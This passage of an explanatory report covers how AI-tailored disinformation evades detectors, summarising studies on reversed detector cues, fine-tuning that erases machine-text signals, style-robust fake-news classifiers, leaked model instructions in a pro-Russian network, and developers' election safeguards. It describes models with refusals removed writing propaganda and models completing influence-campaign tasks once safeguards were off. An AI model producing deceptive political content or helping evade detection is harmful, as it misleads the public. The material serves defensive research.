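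Comparing the requests avoids this problem, because the same 16 models wrote about the same claims in every condition. This comparison gives the opposite result for groups. The classifiers flagged 78.5% of the posts for European conservatives, 75.9% of those for urban residents and 75.4% of those with no target group. Asking for a post aimed at conservatives made it slightly easier to detect. Macko observes that these posts had the most noise, the lowest linguistic quality and the worst fit to their platforms. Noise doesn't obviously explain the difference, though, because it seems to have made the posts of some small Llama models harder to detect.

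As expected, the detection rate was slightly lower for X (74.7%) than for Telegram (77.5%) or Mastodon (77.7%). X limits the length of posts more strictly, and a detector has less text to analyze in a short post. Some of what looks like successful imitation of a platform may therefore be due to the posts being shorter.

The average detection rate varied by language, from 72% in Ukrainian to 82% in Hungarian, with English near the bottom at 75%. The classifiers were also slightly better at catching posts that Macko had requested in support of a false claim (78%) than posts requested against it (75%). The false positive rate is again unknown because there were no tailored posts by people to test.

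### When a cue reverses

A low detection rate may mean that a detector's cues have weakened, or that a cue has reversed, so that a feature that usually marks machine text marks human text instead. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a reversal on StyloBench, a collection of human texts and language models' imitations of their writers.

The literary part uses seven authors, including Jane Austen, Plato and Mark Twain. For each author, the team took 1,000 real passages for testing and trained three small models further on other passages. Each model then received the opening of a test passage, about 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and continued it. The other part uses 1,000 blog posts from 2004. Four larger models received one to three other posts by the same blogger before continuing the opening of a post. StyloBench therefore has a human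 text to compare with every imitation, which the tailored disinformation datasets lack.

The team ran seven statistical detectors on both parts and on M4, a general collection of human and machine text. All seven used GPT-J, an older open-weight model, to calculate probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for four of them on selected models. Lastde measures how the probabilities vary through a text, and entropy measures how uncertain GPT-J is, on average, about the next word.

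| Detector | General text, ChatGPT | Blogs, Qwen2.5-72B | Blogs, GPT-4o | Literature, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Lastde | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Entropy | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The most quoted result is Fast-DetectGPT's average score of 8.71% (0.0871) across the seven authors on literary imitations by Qwen3-4B. In more than nine out of ten pairs, Fast-DetectGPT rated the real passage as more machine-like than the imitation. This reversal was strongest for Austen, at 0.03, and weakest for Bernard Shaw, at 0.15. For imitations by the other two models, the averages were 0.18 and 0.33.

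Gao and colleagues found reversals (AUROCs below 0.5) in 93 of 147 tests on literature (63%) and 25 of 140 on general text (18%). The entropy detector makes this difference look smaller. They treated high entropy as a sign of machine writing, but the machine texts in M4 mostly had low entropy, so the detector was already reversed on general text. Without it, the figures are 90 of 126 (71%) and 10 of 120 (8%).

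In ordinary news prose, a model tends to use safe, predictable wording while people vary more, so predictability is a good sign of machine writing. But a small model that imitates Austen has learned to use unusual words and long, winding sentences, and it combines them less coherently than she did, so its text can be harder to predict than hers. Because the detector still treats predictable text as machine-written, it ranks Austen's own writing as more likely to come from a machine than the imitation.

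Gao and colleagues checked this by measuring how varied each text's wording was. In a set of news articles, human texts scored higher than machine texts (10.0 against 6.6), but real Austen passages scored lower than machine imitations of them (12.0 against 13.1). They measured variety on only 150 texts of each kind, and Austen was the only author imitated.

Another possible reason for the reversal is that GPT-J's training data included books from Project Gutenberg, the online library that also supplied the real passages. Austen's prose may be predictable to GPT-J because the model was trained on her novels. That would exaggerate the reversal for famous authors, but it would not happen with an ordinary forum member's posts. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Lastde also reversed on GPT-4o's imitations of little-known bloggers.

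### How the reversed direction is found

To locate the reversal, Gao and colleagues ran each text through another model, GPT-2, and recorded its internal activity near the final layer as a long list of numbers. They then looked for a weighted combination of these numbers that is higher for machine texts than for human texts in one collection, general or literary, and lower in the other.

The search works on four texts at a time, one by a machine and one by a person from each collection. Let v_G be the machine text's list minus the human text's list in the general collection, and v_S the same difference in the stylised one. For a direction w, the method multiplies the two differences as measured along w:

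(w · v_G) × (w · v_S)

The product is positive if machine text differs from human text in the same way in both collections, and negative if the difference reverses. The method adds up the products for many sets of four texts and picks the unit-length direction that gives the lowest total.

To see why this works, suppose each text is described by two numbers, the first reflecting predictability and the second the use of long sentences, with v_G = (2, 1) and v_S = (−2, 1). Machine text is then more predictable than human text in general but less predictable in literature, while its sentences are longer in both. The product is 2 × −2 = −4 for predictability and 1 × 1 = 1 for sentence length, so the method selects predictability, the first axis, as the reversed direction.

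With hundreds of numbers, nobody has to try every direction. The sum of the products can be written as wᵀAw, where A is a symmetric matrix built from the differences:

A = Σ ½ (v_G v_Sᵀ + v_S v_Gᵀ)

The lowest value of this expression is the smallest eigenvalue of A, and the matching eigenvector is the direction. In the example, A has −4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the smallest eigenvalue is −4 and its eigenvector is the first axis.

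To test whether the detectors depend on this direction in GPT-2, the team divided M4 and StyloBench into 45 subsets and compared the gap between machine and human texts along the direction with each detector's AUROC. The correlation was stronger than 0.77 for every detector except entropy, for which it was about 0.6 with the opposite sign. The team also shuffled the words of texts into nonsense and sorted the results by their position along the direction. The detectors still separated the two ends of this scale, although the shuffled texts had no meaning or author to detect. When the team sorted the nonsense along an unrelated direction, the detectors performed close to chance.

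Gao and colleagues used the shuffled texts to build a test called StyloCheck, which predicts how much a detector's performance will change on stylised writing. Its predictions correlated with the real changes at above 0.7 in 78% of the runs. But each correlation is based on only seven detectors, so the test needs a trial on other detectors before anyone relies on it.

### What a reversed detector is good for

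An AUROC of 0.09 can be more useful than 0.5, because reversing the ranking gives 0.91. But to know that the ranking should be reversed, the user needs texts of known authorship that resemble the suspicious ones. Platforms also see ordinary machine text alongside stylised text, and the reversed ranking would fail on the ordinary kind. Knowing that a text imitates a blog is not enough to decide whether to reverse the ranking, since Fast-DetectGPT was almost perfect on Qwen2.5-72B's blog posts and close to guessing on GPT-4o's.

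Training a classifier on imitations can help it detect others of the same kind, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of writing. A RoBERTa classifier trained on M4 had an AUROC of almost 1 on that collection but only 0.53 when distinguishing literary imitations from the real authors' writing. Training on literary imitations raised the second figure to almost 1. After that training, the AUROC on blogs was 0.68, and training on M4 and literature together raised it only to 0.72.

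These results don't show that tailored disinformation generally reverses detectors. Continuing a famous novelist's passage is very different from writing a post for rural residents, and the blog imitations, which are closer to that task, gave mixed results. In PerDisNews, Binoculars still flagged 80% of the articles with detailed tailoring. That gives no sign of a reversal, though an AUROC can't be calculated without human articles. StyloBench is a better guide to what could happen if someone trained a model heavily on a community's own writing.

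### Posts from fine-tuned models

Dawkins and colleagues tried something close to that with posts for X. They collected 11,000 human posts on 11 controversial subjects, such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, all from before March 2022, when few posts would have been machine-written. Four models from OpenAI and Meta then wrote posts expressing the same positions. The team then fine-tuned each model on a small, separate set of tweets about random topics and repeated the exercise. Fine-tuning cost no more than $26 per model.

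Posts from the untuned models were easy to detect. A RoBERTa classifier trained on posts by the model it had to detect was 99.9% accurate for GPT-4o but 71.6% accurate for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, where guessing would give 50%. A platform would usually do worse, because it would rarely have labelled posts from a propagandist's private model to train on.

Detectors without such training did much worse. GPTZero, a commercial product, fell from 94.5% on the ordinary GPT-4o to 49.4% on the fine-tuned one. None of the four ready-made detectors exceeded 61% across all the fine-tuned models. In a study with 250 participants, people were 61% accurate on posts by the ordinary GPT-4o and 54% accurate on posts by the fine-tuned version.

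The wording explains much of this. Dawkins and colleagues compared machine-written posts with people's on features such as emojis, using a measure that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that neither kind tends to have more of a feature. The ordinary GPT-4o scored 0.92 on emojis and 0.60 on length, so its posts nearly always had more emojis than people's and were usually longer. After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.05 and 0.08. The model also went from using too many hashtags to using too few. Both features also became weaker clues in the experiment by Pagan and colleagues.

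Fine-tuning mostly erased the statistical cues here instead of reversing them. For the more heavily tuned GPT-4o, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.53, whichever model supplied the probabilities. That is close to chance, so reversing the detector's ranking would not help.

A platform can partly counter this by fine-tuning a model of its own and training a classifier on its output. In an experiment with one small Llama model, the classifier was right 86% of the time when trained on that model's own posts, but 78% when trained on posts from a model tuned in the same way on a different amount of the same material. Posts from the untuned version were almost useless for training, giving an accuracy of 56%. A real platform would know less about the propagandist's model than was assumed in this experiment.

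The fine-tuning taught the models to write like X users in general, not like any particular group, so the results support Macko's evidence that matching a platform's style can hide machine text. Unlike the ten-language study, this experiment compares versions of the same model, so the difference can't come from a better model having written the posts that were harder to detect. Whether tuning on a narrower community would hide text equally well remains untested, and StyloBench suggests that it might produce a reversal instead.

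### Detectors based on style

If tailoring changes how predictable a text is, a detector could look at the habits of style that remain. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) built a style embedding for this purpose in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*. They had a language model paraphrase Reddit posts by about 63,000 people, then trained a second model to recover each original from its paraphrase and two lists of numbers computed from the original. The first list represented the post's meaning and stayed fixed during training, while the second, the style embedding, came to store features missing from both the paraphrase and the first list, such as punctuation, word choice and sentence structure.

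A detector built by Rivera Soto and colleagues averages the embeddings of a few texts known to come from a language model, then checks how close a new text is to that average. They measured performance with a version of the AUROC that counts only thresholds with a false positive rate of at most 1%, and on which guessing still scores 0.5. With five samples, their detector scored 0.96, compared with 0.69 for Binoculars and 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT. The samples gave it a large advantage, since the other two detectors had none. With a single sample, it scored 0.69, the same as Binoculars.

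This approach suits an investigator who has found part of a campaign and wants to find the rest, but it is less useful for judging the first suspicious post. Earlier research cited by the team gives some reason to think it would work on tailored text, because stylistic cues persisted when models took on particular personas. But a persona in a prompt changes a model's style much less than fine-tuning does, and the team tested the approach on ordinary machine text.

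Rivera Soto and colleagues also describe a version that needs no samples from the suspected model. It learns the region where machine texts cluster and treats anything far from it as human, assuming that people's styles vary more than models' do. A similar assumption failed for literary imitation in StyloBench, so this version may be more vulnerable to tailoring than the one that uses samples.

StyleDecipher, a detector by Li and colleagues, has GPT-3.5 rewrite a text and measures how much changes. Language models tend to alter human writing more than machine writing, which already resembles their own output. The detector counts the word sequences the two versions share and the edits needed to turn one into the other, and it compares embeddings of their meaning. A classifier then combines the results. If turning a 20-word text into its rewrite takes five edits, the edit score is 1 − 5/20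 = 0.75. A higher score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

StyleDecipher averaged an AUROC of 0.89 across news, code, student essays and Yelp reviews, compared with 0.79 for Fast-DetectGPT. The machine texts came mostly from GPT-3.5 or models of its generation, and none were tailored to an audience. Tailoring could plausibly defeat the method, because if a model writes in a forum's slang and GPT-3.5 rewrites the slang in standard English, the many edits would make the text look human.

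Machine-written text is even harder to detect when people deliberately disguise it. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a yearly series of detection contests, treats this as an unsolved problem.

### How often a flag is right

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common machine-written posts are. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 posts, of which 200 (2%) are machine-written. Its detector has a true positive rate of 0.77, as in the ten-language study, and an assumed false positive rate of 0.05.

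| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 200 | 154 |
| Human-written | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 644 |

Only 154 of the 644 flags, or about 24%, are right. The other 490 are on text written by people. If better tailoring lowered the true positive rate to 0.67, the share of correct flags would drop to 21%. If the false positive rate were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the share would rise from 24% to 61%. The false positive rate therefore matters more here than the whole effect of tailoring, but the two studies of tailored disinformation could not measure it.

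The risk of a false positive is unlikely to be the same for everyone. Geng and Poibeau cite research in which false positives fell disproportionately on scholars who are not native speakers of English or who have a distinctive style, and a test in which a detector flagged up to 8% of genuine research abstracts. Members of a community with its own way of writing may run a similar risk. If a platform trained a classifier on imitations of their style without enough of their real posts, the classifier could flag the people whom the propagandist was imitating.

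Geng and Poibeau point out that researchers have no agreed definition of machine-written text, which may include a person's own argument after a model has translated or polished it. They recommend treating a detector's result as a reference, not as decisive evidence.

A platform can make fewer errors by judging accounts instead of single posts. Suppose it flags an account only if the detector flags at least five of the account's ten latest posts. At the rates in the example, this rule would catch about 99% of accounts run entirely by a model and wrongly flag fewer than one human account in 10,000, if the errors were independent. They are not, because a person whose normal style resembles a model's may be flagged repeatedly, and a model that writes convincingly in a community's style may escape just as consistently.

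## Detecting false claims and campaigns when the style varies

Detecting machine-written text, even perfectly, would be a poor way to find disinformation, because AI text is now so common that most of what a detector flagged would be ordinary, such as recipes and product descriptions. A program has to look for other signs, such as a false claim, a manipulative argument or a group of accounts working together. Tailoring hides some of these signs much better than others.

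### Classifiers that confuse style with truth

A *fake-news classifier* learns from articles that people have labelled real or fake, then predicts the labels of new ones without looking anything up. In the training data, fake stories tend to come from sensational websites and real ones from established newspapers, so a classifier can do well by telling the two kinds of prose apart. *Do You Speak Disinformation?* describes a classifier that reliably identifies deceptive news-like articles from their linguistic and stylistic features, but this approach works only as long as false stories keep their usual style.

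In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) tested how well 13 detectors work when an article's style changes. They used GPT-3.5 to reword fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. The articles came from three collections: PolitiFact (political news), GossipCop (celebrity gossip) and LUN (mainly political news, with satire, hoaxes and propaganda as the fakes). The table gives F1 scores in per cent, averaged over real and fake articles, before and after the rewording. A detector that gave every article the same verdict would score 33.

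| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the original articles | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, without special training | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

RoBERTa lost almost 30 points on LUN, and Llama 2 lost 38. Llama 2 scored only 25.8 on GossipCop, so low that it must have been wrong more often than right. The cues it relied on had come to indicate the opposite label, much as predictability does when a model imitates Jane Austen. The test is harder than real conditions in one respect, because a propagandist has no reason to make true stories look like tabloid ones.

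SheepDog is the remedy that Wu and colleagues developed. GPT-3.5 first rewrote the training articles in four tones, two typical of reliable sources and two typical of unreliable ones. For each article, SheepDog then trains on the original and one rewording of each kind. The training penalises a wrong verdict on the original, and also any difference between the verdicts on the original and its rewordings. If p is the probability of "fake" that SheepDog gives the original, and q the probability it gives a rewording, the second penalty is

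p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The penalty is about 0.79 when p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, 0.04 when q is 0.8 instead, and zero when p and q are equal. Since the versions differ mainly in style, SheepDog can reduce the penalty by giving style less weight. It also learns to predict the reasons GPT-3.5 gave for calling an article fake, such as a lack of credible sources, but this added less than a point on each collection. Without the rewordings, SheepDog did barely better than RoBERTa.

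SheepDog still lost more than seven points on PolitiFact and LUN. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and the test rewordings, so SheepDog might do worse on another model's prose. Training a detector to ignore style doesn't give it factual knowledge, so the detector has to rely on subject matter and on the kinds of claims that were false in its training data. This may be why no detector scored above 76 on GossipCop even before the rewording.

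### Training on the most difficult version

Later detectors apply the same idea to other changes. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used language models to make articles more positive, negative or neutral without changing the facts. Existing detectors tended to label neutral articles real and emotional ones fake. Their detector, AdSent, first has a model rewrite every article in a neutral tone and judges only that version. This removes much of the emotional cue, but each check requires a rewrite, and any fact the rewriter changes can affect the verdict.

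A detector that can handle one kind of rewording may fail on another. *MANTIS* (2026) tested changes in style, in emotion and in "dissemination framing", meaning whether a text reads like public information or like a post written to get shares and comments. Of the GossipCop articles that a Llama model judged correctly in their original form, it got 41 wrong only when the style changed, 42 only when the emotion changed, and 82 only when the framing changed.

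The MANTIS team therefore had GPT-5-mini write six versions of each training article. At each step, the detector trains on the original and on whichever version it currently judges worst. The total penalty is

λ × (penalty on the original) + (1 − λ) × (penalty on the worst version)

On GossipCop the team set λ to about 0.71, so the original counted two and a half times as much as the worst version. The main test measured the share of articles that a detector had judged correctly but then got wrong in at least one of three rewordings. On GossipCop this was 8.61% for SheepDog and 5.06% for MANTIS. On PolitiFact, MANTIS lowered the rate from 8.64% to 7.51%, or by about one article in a test set of 90.

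MANTIS's lead over SheepDog on GossipCop may come partly from its underlying model, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The published version of SheepDog uses the much smaller RoBERTa. Two people checked 60 of the rewordings and found that 2 had not kept the original's factual claims. If about 3% of the test articles no longer make the claim their label was based on, a failure rate of 5% is hard to interpret precisely.

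Other research shows that the problem persists. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested three small language models on the SheepDog collections without training them for the task. Rewording worsened their *calibration*, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *FactGuard* (2025) tries to reduce the influence of style by focusing on the events in an article. *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026) applies SheepDog's idea to captions, and its detector did worse on both test collections without the reworded captions.

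### Matching a claim to a fact-check

In *claim matching*, a program looks for posts that repeat false claims fact-checkers have already examined, so it doesn't have to judge what is true. It uses an embedding that represents meaning instead of style. The program computes embeddings for an archive of fact-checked claims in advance, then computes one for each new post and retrieves the nearest claims.

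The following five sentences all make the same harmless false claim, that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds.

| Manner | Wording |
|---|---|
| News report | "Goldfish retain information for no more than three seconds before it is lost." |
| Forum post | "lol my goldfish forgets me every 3 secs, they all do" |
| Aquarium sign | "Visitors may care to note that the memory of a goldfish does not extend beyond three seconds." |
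| Tabloid | "SHOCK: Your goldfish has NO IDEA who you are THREE SECONDS later!" |
| Grandparent | "Three little ticks of the clock, my dear, and a goldfish has forgotten all about you." |

The forum post and the news report share only the word "goldfish", so a style embedding should place them far apart. A good meaning embedding should still place all five near the same fact-check, in which case tailoring the style would gain a propagandist very little.

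Similar wording can also cause false matches. "Goldfish retain information for no less than three months before it is lost" shares 11 of its 13 words with the news report, in the same order, but is much closer to the truth. Its embedding might be nearer to the false claim's than the grandparent's is. A second step therefore checks, for each retrieved claim, whether the post asserts it. Without this step, the program would also flag posts that repeat a claim to correct it.

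Claim matching should work well on PerDisNews because the dataset's false narratives came from fact-checkers, which makes it an unusually easy case. But a model that tailors an article also adds material that the fact-check won't cover, such as the invented nutrition expert in an article for parents. Claims that are only hinted at are even harder to match. For example, "Ever wondered why your goldfish always looks surprised to see you?" suggests the false claim without stating it.

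### Persuasion techniques and honest advocacy

Detectors can also look for manipulative rhetoric. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, gave language models propaganda tasks and analysed the results with two classifiers, one for identifying propaganda and the other for detecting techniques such as name-calling, flag-waving, loaded language and appeals to fear. These classifiers can flag a text even if nobody has checked its claims. Tailored articles might even be easier to flag, since those in AI-TRAITS used more persuasion techniques than untailored ones.

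The drawback is that honest people use the same techniques. A charity appeals to fear when it warns of a famine, and a newspaper columnist may use loaded language about a tax. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier comparisons of French propaganda with the mainstream press that suggest roughly how often this would cause false alarms. In the first, 78% of the propaganda articles counted as opinion, but so did 55% of the mainstream ones. In the second, 35% of the propaganda articles cited adequate sources, compared with 80% of the mainstream ones.

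Suppose that 50 of 1,000 articles are propaganda. Flagging every opinion article would catch 39 of the 50 but also flag about 520 honest articles, so only 7% of the flags would be right. Flagging every article without adequate sources would catch about 33 and wrongly flag 190, so about 15% of the flags would be right. A trained classifier combines many such signs and should do better than either rule, but it has the same difficulty because propaganda and honest advocacy use the same techniques, though at different rates.

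Icard and colleagues made similar measurements on 2,646 French articles from fake news sites in a more recent campaign. On average, 11% of the sentences in these articles contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the mainstream press. The fake sites' articles were also vaguer and more negative, and they scored lower for objectivity on 19 of 20 topics. However, these are averages over thousands of articles, and a propagandist can ask a model for a neutral tone and a few invented quotations.

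### Replies that change the subject

In *Using LLMs to identify discourse derailment as a potential cue for disinformation*, Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts (2026) define *derailment* as an attempt to force a discussion from one topic to another. Their system uses a language model to write several replies one might expect to a comment, then compares them with the real reply. If the real reply is very different, it may be an attempt at derailment.

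News Arena's *Beat AI disinformation easily now* (2026) gives an example from YouTube comments on BBC News videos. Someone joked that Volodymyr Zelensky must wonder how many foreign secretaries Britain gets through, and the reply called Zelensky a tyrant who bans his opposition. The model's suggested replies, such as "One too many?", continued the joke.

The researchers labelled more than 1,600 comments for 25 features of online discussion. Among the derailing comments, 65% contained a leap in logic, 36% a red herring and 20% a personal attack. The system identified about 77% of derailing comments, a result roughly twice as good as that of existing systems based on the sentiment of individual words. According to Krykoniuk and colleagues, it came close to the level of agreement between human annotators but used different cues than they did, which introduced some bias.

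The 77% figure applies to derailment, which is not the same as disinformation. People often wander off topic, and the figure doesn't show how many innocent comments the system would flag. The method would also miss a false claim that fits the conversation, such as a tailored post about vaccines in a discussion of vaccines. It is therefore most useful as an early warning for moderators, which is how the researchers present it.

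### Leaked instructions and repeated text

Investigators with hundreds of texts from one operation can look for traces of how the operators made them. Icard and colleagues studied French articles from 84 websites in CopyCop, a network that spreads material for the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516. Many of the sites impersonated real news outlets. The team compared the articles with 2,385 that journalists wrote in the same year.

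The best evidence was text that the operators had failed to delete. On 50 of the 84 sites, at least one article contained what looked like part of a model's instructions or its comments on them. One article ended with the model's ten-point checklist of the instructions it had followed. According to the checklist, the model had rewritten an article in French, removed references to other media, condemned Emmanuel Macron and Zelensky, and described Vladimir Putin favourably.

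The team used a language model to find these leaks and sorted them into three kinds. Comments about the writing task appeared in 115 articles, claims to an identity, such as an expert with 30 years of experience, in 81, and stray pieces of English in 42. These 238 articles are 9% of the collection, so a search for leaks in individual articles would miss the other 91%. Nobody checked the results against human labels, and some may be wrong. For example, one piece of stray English is an invitation to subscribe to the latest posts by email, a common line on blogs that could have come from the website's software.

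The checklist also helps explain the differences in wording. An instruction to leave out other media would reduce quotations, and one to condemn politicians would make articles more negative. But the checklist comes from a single article, and the two collections differ in their authors, aims and outlets as well as in any instructions.

Repeated text was the second sign. Nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the journalists' articles. This shows that the sites recycled material, but people can also do that by copying and pasting. Campaigns can also easily avoid repeating sentences. ScienceBlog's *AI Makes Lies Look Like the Truth* describes a study of "AIPasta", in which AI paraphrases replace the identical messages of older campaigns. The paraphrases made a claim seem more widely shared while evading detectors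 of AI text. Alethea, a company that has investigated networks of fake accounts, calls slightly varied replies to prominent posts "PromptPasta". A search for identical sentences would miss both, but a meaning embedding could still group the paraphrases, even without a fact-check to match them to.

### Which model wrote the articles?

Insikt Group had earlier attributed the CopyCop articles to models from Meta's Llama 3 family, including versions that others had altered to remove refusals. Icard and colleagues tested this attribution with RAIDAR, a method that, like StyleDecipher, measures how much a model changes a text when rewriting it. If Llama 3 models wrote the CopyCop articles, they should change those articles less than the ones journalists wrote.

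All three suspected Llama models changed the propaganda less than the journalism. So did Mistral and Zephyr, a model based on Mistral, though nobody had suspected either. The difference was largest for Mistral. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed the propaganda more than the journalism. The researchers conclude that the result supports the Llama attribution and suggests that Mistral models may also have been involved.

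The evidence for either model is weak. A model might also make fewer changes to the fake sites' articles because they are simpler or more repetitive, whoever wrote them. Across the seven models, the difference between the two collections explained only about 2% of the variation in scores that remained after accounting for the other factors. RAIDAR can also compare only the models an investigator includes, and each one took an average of 95.5 hours on a graphics processor. The leaks are much stronger evidence that a language model was involved than RAIDAR's results are of which model it was.

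### Can a persona be too consistent?

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) suggests looking for accounts that stay in character too well. Four small models that can run on ordinary hardware played eight political personas, such as a sarcastic far-right one, in 180 discussions from ChangeMyView. They wrote 11,520 replies and never refused. A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how well its style, tone and political position fitted the persona.

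The median scores for the four models were between 4.1 and 4.3. When the judge could also see the discussion, they dropped by only 0.12 points for replies to the original post and by almost nothing for replies to a counter-argument. The personas' political positions were also stable across topics. For the typical persona, the standard deviation of the ideology scores was only about 6% of their average, although for one it was 23%. Olejnik argues that real people vary more, so an account that keeps the same position and rhetoric in every context deserves a closer look.

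Olejnik proposes this detector but doesn't test it. The experiment had no human accounts for comparison, so it can't show that people are less consistent than the models. Many committed partisans make the same points in the same tone for years. The models also received the same description of their persona before every reply, which encourages consistency. The judge was a version of one of the four models. Olejnik also cites research by Kovač and colleagues in which most language models expressed a persona's values less consistently than people do.

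The narrow range of tones in the models' CARE comments gives the idea some support. A fair test would compare the variation within accounts run by models with the variation within accounts run by equally committed human partisans. If the signal proved real, an operator could try to weaken it by giving each persona some moods and changes of mind.

### Timing, accounts and shared sources

An operation can give each of its accounts a different writing style and still post from all of them at once. The European Commission notes in an article on AI and disinformation that it is just as important to understand who amplifies a story and whether they are coordinated. NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026) likewise treats technical and behavioural evidence as separate parts of an investigation.

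Timing is the simplest signal. Suppose two unconnected accounts each post ten times a day at random moments. On average, they will post within ten seconds of each other about once every six weeks. Five such coincidences in one afternoon would be very hard to explain by chance. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, which would produce more than a million coincidences a day by chance. A platform therefore has to look for pairs or groups that coincide repeatedly. It also has to allow for news events, when thousands of strangers post at the same moment.

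Shared sources are a similar signal. Two accounts that link to the same six articles on an obscure website probably have something unusual in common, unlike two that link to the day's main BBC story. This signal is particularly hard to hide by tailoring the writing style. The French advertising agency in Anthropic's 2026 report could give its 250 fake accounts any style, but they still had to send readers to the agency's own sites.

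The accounts may also be linked by signs such as the same creation date, similar profiles or a habit of sharing each other's posts. A platform can check whether they use the same device or internet connection, but outside researchers usually can't see that data.

None of these signals shows that a message is false. Trade unions, fan clubs and churches also ask their members to post at the same time and share the same link. The signals also fail when an operation pays real people. *When Attribution Fails*, a paper for a January 2027 conference, discusses Tenet Media, through which the Russian state financed well-known American podcasters. The podcasters were real people expressing their own opinions, so there were no fake accounts to find. The paper compares the rhetoric of 6,437 podcast episodes, including 405 from Tenet, on features such as emotional sequence and persuasive techniques. But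 a sincere podcaster with no foreign funding may use the same rhetoric, so honest advocacy is still hard to tell from a funded campaign.

### Private messages and new claims

Most of these methods need text that someone can collect. Outside researchers cannot read private conversations, and the platform may not be able to either, especially if they are encrypted. The cloned account of the Iranian activist, for example, sent messages directly to the activist's contacts, so only they could have compared a message with a fact-check. There was also no public thread to derail and, with a single account, no coordination between accounts to detect.

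New claims are the other large gap. Claim matching can't work until someone has published a fact-check, and by then a post may have reached most of the people it will reach. A language model without access to current information has a similar problem. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* points out that models may not have been trained on recent events and can invent an answer when they lack information. It describes a browser extension that has a model search the web first, but searching helps little if nobody has reported on the claim yet.

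Style-robust classifiers can at least classify a new claim. The PolitiFact and GossipCop tests partly check this, because their test articles are more recent than the training articles. But the result is still a guess based on the claim's resemblance to older stories. Signs of coordination between accounts don't depend on the claim, so they may appear first if the operation uses enough accounts.

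Tailoring makes the problem of new claims worse when it changes the content as well as the style. A national rumour reworded for fifty towns needs only one fact-check. If a model instead invents a different local incident for each town, fact-checkers have fifty new claims to check, each of which may reach too few people for them to notice it.

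## What developers, platforms, lawmakers and readers can do

Tailored disinformation succeeds only if someone writes it, it reaches its audience, and readers believe it. AI developers can interfere with the writing, platforms and lawmakers can act mainly on the delivery, and readers can learn to be harder to persuade. The most difficult case for all of them is an unpaid post that an open-weight model has written under an invented person's name.

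### Developers' rules and tests

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans campaign messages written for individuals or segments of the electorate, even if the messages aren't deceptive and a person checks each one before sending it. Users also can't have OpenAI's models decide which voter should get which message, though they can get help with a speech or slogan that a person will deliver. These rules apply to everyone, but only to messages for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. None of the six false claims in PerDisNews concerns any of these. A separate rule in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) forbids deceiving people about the origin of AI-generated content, which could cover posts by invented people on any subject.

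Anthropic bars users from running deceptive political campaigns, creating fake content to influence political debate or spreading misleading information about voting, according to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). In its tests, the company counts creating campaign content as a legitimate use.

Those tests, published in April 2026, included 600 requests about elections, half of them harmful. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Anthropic also simulated longer conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, and the rates fell to 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet. Tests with single requests therefore probably make a model look safer than it is against a patient operator. If each attempt were independent, a model that responds appropriately 94% of the time would have about a 46% chance of failing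 at least once in ten attempts, but repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice the account.

Anthropic also tested, for the first time, whether its models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic says they would still need substantial human direction.

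Anthropic was grading its own models, and these results don't show how other companies' models would perform. The July test by Quelle and colleagues found very large differences between developers. Anthropic's published results also don't show whether naming an audience makes its models more likely to comply. In the tests by Leite and colleagues, naming one raised compliance by up to 10 percentage points.

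### Monitoring accounts

Developers can refuse a harmful request, and monitoring the account over time can reveal what else its user is doing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and those requests gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort to suppress dissent.

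Both companies ban the accounts they catch and publish some of what they find. Anthropic also shares intelligence from its cases with authorities and other companies where appropriate, which can help them find the same operators elsewhere. But operators have often published something before they are banned, and they can open new accounts or switch to another model.

None of these measures binds someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. A licence may forbid deception, but the developer is unlikely to find out when someone breaks it. Company policies therefore mainly hinder people who want the strongest closed models or lack the skill to run a model themselves.

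### How a text watermark works

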